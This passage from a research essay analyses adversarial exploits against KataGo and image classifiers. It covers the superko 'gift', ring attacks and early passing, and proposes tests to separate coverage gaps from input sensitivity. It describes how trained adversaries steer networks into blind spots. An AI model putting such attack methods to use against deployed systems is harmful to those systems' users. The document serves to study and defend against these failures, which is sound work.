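- In sequence: the adversary steers the victim into a kind of situation that training hardly contained, then needs a precise trigger to make it fail there. Reaching the situation would not be enough, and small changes to the trigger would often restore the right answer.
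- By interaction: the victim's output is more sensitive where its training was thin. Harmless changes would then cause more errors in rare situations than in common ones, and training on the rare situations would make the output steadier there.
- Through a shared root: one shortcut that the victim learned makes it fail in rare situations and also overreact to small changes. Removing the shortcut should reduce both kinds of failure.

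Experiments on image classifiers support the interaction, but no published adversarial-policy exploit clearly shows any of the three. The gift exploit against KataGo comes closest to a sequence, but it also involves a different fault, in which the network reacts too little to a change that matters.

### How KataGo gives away two stones

Go's basic ko rule stops two players from endlessly retaking a single stone from each other. The superko rule forbids repeating any earlier position. The gift games use positional superko, under which a position counts as repeated regardless of whose turn it is.

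In an example position, three points, A, B and C, lie in a row. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. All the other points next to A hold KataGo's stones, and all the other points next to B and C hold the adversary's.

1. KataGo plays on C. Its stones on B and C now share one liberty, at A.
2. The adversary plays on A and captures both.
3. KataGo would like to play on B again and capture the stone on A. That would leave a KataGo stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before step 1, so positional superko forbids it.
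4. KataGo plays somewhere else. The adversary plays on B, which turns C into an eye.

If the adversary's group already has one eye, the new eye makes it safe. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person would connect the stones at the start by playing on A.

Even when the recapture is legal, KataGo gains nothing from the gift, because the board returns to its earlier state with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed. Situational superko allows the recapture because it forbids a repeated board only if the same player is to move. KataGo trained under several ko rules and receives the current one as an input, so changing the rule can turn the same gift from a wasted move into a disaster. Go programmers already knew about this shape. A draft in the forum thread *KataGo planned rules* included an extra way to end the game to stop this cycle from continuing forever under the basic ko rule.

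The team's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when losing them did no harm, and did so several more times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would save the adversary's dead group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It was still ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

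The adversary's 91% win rate came against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues take as the threshold for superhuman play. More search helps because, as Wu explains, the blind spot is only two or three moves deep. Once a simulation has played out the gift and the capture, the recapture is no longer legal, and the adversary's second eye soon appears. KataGo misses the danger only if it uses too few of its visits on that part of the board.

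### Does the gift need a precise trigger?

Pelrine used the gift exploit to beat KataGo at a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could still build the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The team suspects that the adversary also has to balance the value of moves across the whole board. If another move looks much better, KataGo will play that instead, and if KataGo searches the gift move too closely, it will find the problem.

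The gift adversary did worse against older versions of KataGo, yet when Wu examined older networks, they misjudged the positions it produced too. The error therefore seems widespread, but these results also suggest that an adversary must carefully tailor its play to a particular network to make it choose moves based on that error.

This looks like a rare situation followed by a precise trigger, but the precision may come from the search rather than from local sensitivity. The network could misjudge every such gift by about the same amount, while small differences elsewhere on the board determine whether the search corrects the error. Researchers could test this by moving stones far from the gift, without changing the right move, and comparing KataGo's choices with and without search. If KataGo nearly always favoured the gift without search, and its choices varied only with search, local sensitivity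 would not be the explanation.

Some ring attacks on the repaired KataGo also require precision. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of them at 512 visits, and the successful game included a move that threatened to cut off the ring's "tail" while filling one of the ring's liberties. Pelrine copied a later attack, which used a larger ring, on the third attempt at 4,096 visits, so the need for precision varies widely even among attacks on the same network.

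### When a network reacts too little

KataGo's network ignores the superko rule in these positions. Wu attributes this to how rarely the rule matters when the shape comes up in ordinary games. If the shape appeared in 1% of ten million training games and the rule mattered in one in a thousand of those, the network would train on 100,000 games with the shape, but the rule would matter in only 100. A network that ignored the rule would still be right about the shape 99.9% of the time.

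The input that marks forbidden moves changes too late to help the network avoid the gift. Before the gift, KataGo's own stone occupies the point where it would later need to recapture, so the mark can appear only after the adversary has captured. To avoid the gift without search, the network has to combine the rule setting with the order of the next few moves.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied this kind of failure in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A network is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the correct answer changes.

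| | Network's answer stays the same | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | No fault | Excessive sensitivity |
| Correct answer changes | Excessive invariance | No fault, if the new answer is correct |

Their main experiment used a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, as many as the picture has pixel values, and can reconstruct the picture exactly from that list. The classifier uses a few of these numbers, one score for each class, and ignores the rest.

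1. Run two pictures of different things through the network.
2. Take the class scores from the first picture and the ignored numbers from the second.
3. Run the network backwards on this combination to produce a new picture.

The new picture looked like the second one but had exactly the same class scores as the first, even across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as two standard classifiers, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%. A similar attack worked on ResNet152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

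The researchers blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence. If a few features are enough to label the training pictures, training need not make the network use the others. They propose training a second network to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to prevent the second from succeeding.

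### Why this fits neither explanation neatly

Excessive invariance is the opposite of local sensitivity, so making the network smoother would not fix it and could make it worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for small changes that would make people read a digit differently, such as turning a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of its 784 pixels. To choose the changes, an automated method slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits and used the closest match as a guide. They also made some examples by hand.

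One tested classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct answer. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. People gave a new label to 88% of the examples altered by hand, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. On the examples altered automatically, it agreed with them on 60%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to such attacks than undefended ones.

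Pixel distance does not match differences in meaning. For any picture, there is a smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. A classifier that keeps its label only under smaller changes can still be fooled by larger ones that preserve the meaning. If it also keeps its label under larger changes, it will mislabel the picture whose meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. The coverage explanation also depends on such a distance.

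Limited coverage is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, and it reached 100% accuracy. But they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, which used only the numbers that the first ignored, did not fail in this way, so the training data contained enough information to avoid the error. The researchers conclude that a lack of data was not the cause. However, the path between the spheres passed through combinations of numbers that ordinary training points do not produce, so one could still argue that training lacked examples that required the network to use the ignored information.

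The cause of the gift exploit is similarly open to argument. Training covered the shape and the rule separately, but rarely positions in which the rule determined the shape's outcome. Training on additional ordinary games with the shape would only strengthen the network's tendency to ignore the rule. Wu's repair instead used positions in which the rule mattered.

The same mistake can also count as either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on the image the attacker started from. Jacobsen and colleagues show this for attacks with no limit on the size of the change. Suppose a classifier calls a picture of a cat a dog. The classifier was too sensitive if the attacker started with a correctly classified cat and altered it slightly, but too invariant if the attacker started with a dog and altered it until it became a cat.

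### Is the output less stable where training was thin?

Melamed and colleagues' theorem about weights that training never changes is the clearest evidence that the two causes interact, because in that case limited coverage directly causes the sensitivity. Novak and colleagues' finding that image networks are more sensitive to input changes between training images than near them also supports an interaction.

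In Go, the pairs of closed and broken rings that Wang and colleagues compared cannot settle the question, because one position in each pair belongs to the category that KataGo misjudges and the other does not. Their paper also shows a game in which KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss, while the adversary's own estimate changed much more slowly. Such swings would be expected if KataGo's output were unstable in unfamiliar positions, but they came during a ko fight, in which the players repeatedly retake a stone and a single move can matter a great deal. A better test would add meaningless stones to ring positions, keeping the ring closed, and compare the swings in KataGo's estimate with those from similar additions to ordinary positions.

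### One shortcut behind both failures

An image classifier that relies on a faint texture instead of an animal's shape could fail in both ways. A slight change to the texture would flip its answer, and it would mislabel a rare picture that combined one animal's shape with another's texture. It would also react too little to changes in shape. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that such narrow learning underlies adversarial failures in general.

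Tramèr and colleagues trace two opposite faults to different features. A classifier becomes too sensitive when it relies on fragile features, and too invariant when it relies on features that are hard to disturb but just happen to predict the label in one dataset. Both faults persist because the dataset is narrower than the real task. The researchers argue that adding suitably altered training images could reduce both. That would fit a common origin in the data better than a single shortcut.

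KataGo has shown both kinds of weakness. It misjudges rings, and it changes its move when Lan and colleagues add meaningless stones. One shortcut need not cause both. If one did, the ring training since December 2022 should also have made KataGo less vulnerable to added stones, but nobody seems to have checked whether it has.

### Passing too early

The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo without a large capture. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones there. As the team's website *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, KataGo could easily have captured most of them. Instead, KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and the game ended. The opponent scored its corner, while KataGo got no points for empty areas bordering the weak stones.

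This opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training. That was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, compared with 14% for the ring attack. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

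Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too unlike KataGo's self-play. Several results support this explanation. The opponent's much smaller network had trained on such games, and its typical error in predicting the score was about 2 points, compared with 223 for KataGo's network. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. Those losses disappeared when the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, so they did not depend on a precise pattern of stones.

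The newer KataGo was harder to trick. A program that played random moves around the edge won 45% of games when KataGo had Black and did not search, mostly because White receives points for moving second. The trained opponent won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. But as it specialised in the newer network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%, so it had learned something specific to the newer network. It could not beat KataGo with even a little search, at 32 visits or more.

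### Was it only a scoring trick?

Critics objected that KataGo had won these games, because human players would have agreed to remove the weak stones before counting. Some suspected that KataGo had passed to be polite, as people do when a game is clearly over. In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter noted that automatic removal of dead stones does not change the best play or the score, except in decisions about when to pass.

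Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. KataGo receives the rules as an input, and the team had switched off the optional features that make it pass more like a person. Wu estimates that these exact rules made up only a few percent of its training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting rules whose differences should not matter here. No other set of rules was more common. KataGo trained on about 57 million games, so even 3% would be 1.7 million.

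The reply shows that passing was a real mistake, though one with little bearing on games between people. The mistake may also reflect excessive invariance. Under the territory-scoring option in KataGo's published rules, two passes lead to a cleanup phase instead of ending the game, so an early pass need not be fatal. If KataGo's network passed just as readily under both kinds of scoring, it would be ignoring the rule that made the pass a mistake, as it does with superko. Changing the scoring setting in the same positions would test this.

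### Mistakes that come from outside the network

Timbers and colleagues found a related weakness in their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games by self-play. Their opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, and AlphaZero lost under computer scoring although it had predicted a win. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that people would have counted these games as wins for AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

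Their best guess, which is a coverage explanation, is that AlphaZero had met such boards only at the start of self-play and had since forgotten that passing there loses. They compare the exploit to finding an image of noise that a classifier calls a dog, rather than altering a photograph of a dog until the classifier calls it a car.

In one case, though, the search found the mistake and AlphaZero passed anyway. The network had rated passing as a certain win, so the search visited it many times. Further visits brought the estimate down to 0.23, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. But AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits, not the one with the best estimate. If passing has already received 500 of 800 visits, no other move can overtake it. The network's error started the problem, but the rule for choosing a move kept AlphaZero from acting on the lower estimate.

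The team's hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early created a failure that involves neither limited coverage nor local sensitivity. The rule forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside territory that is provably its own. This is harmful in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that set up such standoffs and forced KataGo to break them. In one example, the rule makes KataGo give up its stones in the corner and lose by 25.5 points, whereas without the rule it passes and wins by 8.5.

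## Which tests would identify the cause of a new exploit?

KataGo's losses in standoffs came from a hand-written rule, so a researcher with a new exploit should first find out which part of the system caused the losing move. In Go, this means finding the move that gave up the most value, comparing the move the network rated highest with the one the search selected, and checking whether any rules restricted the selection. Whoever judges the moves must not share the victim's blind spot, so a human expert may be safer than another Go program.

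If the network caused the failure, the researcher can measure how unfamiliar the input was and how easily a small change to it alters the network's answer, then run experiments that change one factor at a time. These tests need many saved failures, along with similar inputs that the victim handled correctly.

### How unfamiliar was the input?

The most direct test is to count similar cases in the training data. If limited coverage caused the failure, there should be few, whereas local input sensitivity could cause it even if there are many. The count depends on how the researcher defines "similar", so the definition should come first. The count also needs a comparison, because if the victim does well in other equally rare situations, rarity alone can't explain the failure.

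Measuring the distance to the nearest training example avoids having to define a category, but the result depends on which distance is used. A training photograph with a small adversarial perturbation is always very close in pixels to its original, which is in the training set. Every such perturbation would therefore seem familiar if measured by pixel distance, even one along a direction that never varied in the training data.

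Distances between the network's internal features can also mislead, because the network may not have learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A standard distance measure rated a random dog picture as less familiar than a random picture of a trained class only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar pictures worked badly for others. A researcher who picks the features after seeing an exploit can therefore make almost any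 exploit look unfamiliar.

The density of internal activations measures how common the victim's internal state is in ordinary use. It was low when Gleave and colleagues' robots faced adversarial opponents, but small perturbations also lower it. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) compared attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with their originals and found that density fell in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. The attacked pictures also usually had lower density than copies with the same amount of random noise. Low density therefore cannot show whether the victim faces a new type of situation or a slightly altered familiar one.

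The attacked model's uncertainty is no better a guide. Feinman and colleagues estimated it by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the answers varied. When an attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83% of the attacked pictures produced more uncertainty than their originals, but only 4% did when the same attack continued well past that point.

Another option is a generative model, which learns to imitate its training data and can estimate how likely an input would be under that data. One would expect unfamiliar inputs to get low likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures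 averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. With 3,072 dimensions per picture, the difference is

(3.464 − 2.389) × 3,072 ≈ 3,302 bits

so the model rated a typical house number as about 2^3,302 times likelier than a typical picture of the kind it had trained on. Two other types of generative model made the same mistake.

Simplicity is part of the reason. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple pictures always got the highest likelihoods, and that correcting for complexity made the measure much more useful. A robot opponent lying still might also get a high likelihood because it is simple.

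The most likely single input may never occur in practice. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether likelihoods are typical instead of merely high. This caught several of the difficult cases.

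Density also depends on how the data are described. Take squares whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Described by side length, they are equally dense everywhere. Described by area, they are ten times as dense at a side of 0.1 as at a side of 1. Li and colleagues make this point in general terms. They also found that deliberately worsening one model of the familiar data improved its detection of unfamiliar data. A novelty score is therefore most useful for comparing an exploit with control inputs under several measures.

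### How fragile is the answer?

The gradient shows how steeply the output changes with the input. If sensitivity is the cause, slopes should be steep at inputs the victim gets right. But doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the slopes without changing any labels, so the researcher should divide the gap between the top two scores by the slope of that gap. The result is the exact distance to the nearest change of label for a linear classifier, but only an estimate for a deep network.

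Some defences flatten a model's gradients without removing the errors near the original input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that several such defences did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so a test with random noise can expose them. In Go, a stone is either present or absent, so it is better to test by adding real stones than to rely on gradients.

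Searching for the smallest input change that alters the output measures fragility more directly, but it can miss closer errors. For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found a change of total length 0.189 that made a classifier label it "miniature poodle". A search that accepted any wrong label found a change of length 0.024, about an eighth as large, that produced the label "indri".

A short distance also doesn't show that the original input was familiar. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured how far inputs were from the region that various classifiers label "truck", and found that photographs of other things were only slightly closer than random static.

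Researchers can also add random noise to a failing input and count how often the failure survives. Most of the noisy copies should still fail if the cause is limited coverage, but many should recover if it is local sensitivity. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise easily changed the labels of attacked pictures but rarely those of the originals. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses this effect to detect attacks and infer the true label.

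The share of neighbours that fail depends on where the attack stopped. Suppose the failure region is enormous, covering every input beyond a flat boundary, and noise typically moves the input by 0.1 in any one direction. If the attack stops 0.01 past the boundary, 54% of the neighbours fail. If it stops 0.2 past the boundary, 98% fail. The researcher should therefore push the attack further and repeat the count at several depths.

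*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows that adding random noise to a correctly classified input in high dimensions is very unlikely to find an error, even if one is close. If a thousand noisy copies of the input produce no errors, that is only weak evidence that the victim is stable.

Randomised smoothing turns such counts into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier that takes a vote: it adds noise to a picture many times and returns the original classifier's most common answer. If that answer gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up gets a share q, no change shorter than the certified radius can alter the result:

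certified radius = (σ/2) × [z(p) − z(q)]

Here σ is the noise per pixel, and z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) computes this radius around the failing input, which measures how broad the failure is. The radius should be large if limited coverage caused the failure and small if sensitivity did. But the guarantee applies to the voting classifier, and the original classifier may still classify many points within the radius differently.

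Researchers should try several noise levels because, according to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the certified radius for a narrow region eventually falls to zero as the noise grows. They should also look at individual radii, because Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average.

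### How large is the region of failure?

Training tends to correct errors on the examples it includes, so a broad region of failure suggests a coverage gap. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 positions of some kind and the victim fails on 1% of that kind. About 100 training positions would fall in the region of failure, and each would push the network towards the right answer. If the victim fails on only one in 140,000, roughly the rate at which Lan and colleagues' altered boards produced losing moves, probably none of the 10,000 would fall in that region. A small fault can therefore survive even where the training data has many examples.

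This inference can fail in both directions. Perturbation attacks on photographs often reach broad regions of pixel space. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that many attacked images lie in regions fairly dense with errors. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a 25-dimensional space of attacks on handwritten digits that worked on two networks.

Ford and colleagues explain how an error can be very close to an input and still belong to a large region of errors. If a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors, and random noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33σ away, or 0.23 for σ = 0.1. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noisy copies typically lie 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than the errors found by random noise, though all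 of them lie beyond the same boundary. The distances Ford and colleagues measured in real networks were close to this prediction.

Conversely, a gap in training coverage can produce narrow failures. This can happen because some weights are untrained, or because the victim has trained on some kinds of ring and now fails only on scattered exceptions.

Breadth is therefore more informative when the researcher varies features that matter to the task. For a ring, these include its size, its location and the group inside it. The researcher should draw cases at random from a category defined in advance and report the share that fail. If most fail despite large changes in these features, a coverage gap is likely. However, an excessively invariant network can produce the same pattern, so the researcher should also check whether training included cases where the information it ignores changed the answer.

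### Changing one factor at a time

One test uses **unfamiliar inputs that nobody optimised**. If these cause as many failures as the adversary does, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the exploit. Gleave and colleagues' random and motionless opponents did little harm, but they may never have reached the postures that make the victim fail. A closer control would replay the adversary's recorded movements in new games, where they no longer respond to the victim. For pictures, the researcher can choose at random whether to reverse each pixel's change, which keeps the size of every change but breaks the optimised pattern. Copying that pattern onto another photograph would be a poor control, because *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proves that one attack can work on many pictures of the same class.

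**Minimal edits.** A small edit that preserves the correct answer should often fix the victim's error if the cause is sensitivity, but rarely if the cause is coverage. An edit that changes the correct answer tests for excessive invariance. The main danger is that adding even one stone can move a position out of the category that causes the failure, as the ring-breaking edits show.

Accidental differences between paired inputs can be just as misleading. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures with heavy added noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on published versions saved as compressed files, though people can hardly see the difference. Both inputs should therefore go through the same processing.

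The researcher can train four copies of the victim: one with varied examples of the neglected situation, one with a penalty on how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, one with both, and one with neither. If coverage is the cause, the examples should help with new cases of the same kind and the penalty should do little. If sensitivity is the cause, the penalty should help without any new examples. Noisy or attacked copies of existing examples are a bad choice for the added data because training on them also reduces sensitivity.

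Side effects of training and differences in ordinary skill can both obscure the cause of an exploit. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarially trained classifiers coped worse with new backgrounds and viewpoints because they relied more on misleading correlations. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that accuracy on ordinary pictures fully explained the correlation between errors under attack and errors on unfamiliar data. The four copies should therefore be about equally good at the ordinary task. Each should also face newly trained adversaries, since repaired versions of KataGo beat the old adversaries but lost to new ones.

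**Giving the system more search** should quickly correct isolated errors, while errors that persist along every line of play should remain even with much more search. But search can also correct a widespread error that is punished within a few moves, as with KataGo's gifts, so the researcher needs to record how many moves ahead the punishment comes. Image classifiers don't search, and taking a vote over noisy copies of the input is only a loose substitute.

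### A two-by-two experiment

The two causes may also work together. To find out, a researcher can test familiar and unfamiliar inputs, each with and without a small perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In Go, the unfamiliar inputs could be ring positions and the perturbation a meaningless stone. The failure rates in this table are invented:

| | Unchanged | Slightly perturbed |
|---|---|---|
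| Familiar input | 1% | 8% |
| Unfamiliar input | 12% | 85% |

The perturbation adds 7 percentage points on familiar inputs, and unfamiliarity adds 11 without a perturbation. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be

1 + 7 + 11 = 19%

The rate is 85%, so the other 66 points come from the interaction. With 200 inputs in each cell, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 8 points. Limited coverage alone would have produced high rates across the bottom row, and sensitivity alone would have produced them down the right-hand column.

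The interaction looks different on other scales, for which *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas. On the ratio scale, the perturbation multiplies the failure rate by 8 and unfamiliarity multiplies it by 12, so the predicted rate with both is 96%. On the odds scale, which uses failures divided by successes, the predicted rate is 54%. The observed 85% is lower than the first prediction and higher than the second.

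*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale, so finding an interaction proves little. The researcher should choose the scale in advance and publish the rates for all four combinations of the factors. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends a ratio scale when one factor creates a vulnerable group and another then acts on it. That resembles an adversary that steers the victim into a rare situation before triggering the error, but ratios stop making sense when they predict rates above 100%.

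A real example comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, who tested adversarially trained classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and on unfamiliar versions, including other collections and pictures with blur, fog or noise. The classifier that did best under attack on ordinary pictures had these failure rates:

| | Unchanged | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pictures | 6.8% | 29.3% |
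| Unfamiliar pictures | 24.0% | 55.6% |

Adding the effects predicts 46.5%, so the combination did 9.1 points more harm than expected. Combining them on the odds scale predicts about 64%, and by that measure the combination did less harm than expected. The evidence for an interaction in this classifier is therefore weak, whereas the invented 85% is well above both corresponding predictions.

Even a large interaction wouldn't prove that the output is less stable on unfamiliar inputs. The victim may be closer to changing its answer on those inputs, so that the same movement in its output causes more failures. Recording how far the output moves, as well as whether the answer changes, would distinguish these possibilities.

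### Which tests have researchers run?

In the table, "robots" means simulated robots facing adversarial opponents, and "no" means that no published test seems to exist.

| Test | Coverage predicts | Sensitivity predicts | Robots | Go programs | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count similar training cases | Few | Often many | No | No | Artificial data only |
| Density of activations | Low | Low or normal | Yes | No | Yes |
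| Nearest change of output | Often far from familiar inputs | Close to familiar inputs | No | Yes, with added stones | Yes |
| Random neighbours of a failure | Most fail | Many recover | No | No | Yes |
| Certified radius around a failure | Large | Small | No | No | Yes |
| Unoptimised unfamiliar inputs | Many failures | Few failures | Yes | Early passing only | Yes |
| Minimal edits that keep the answer | Failure remains | Failure often disappears | No | Hand-picked pairs | Yes |
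| Data against smoothness penalty | Data helps more | Penalty helps more | Data only | Data only | Both, rarely separated |
| More search | Helps slowly | Helps quickly | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Two-by-two | Unfamiliar inputs fail even unperturbed | Perturbed inputs fail even when familiar | No | No | Yes, after adversarial training |
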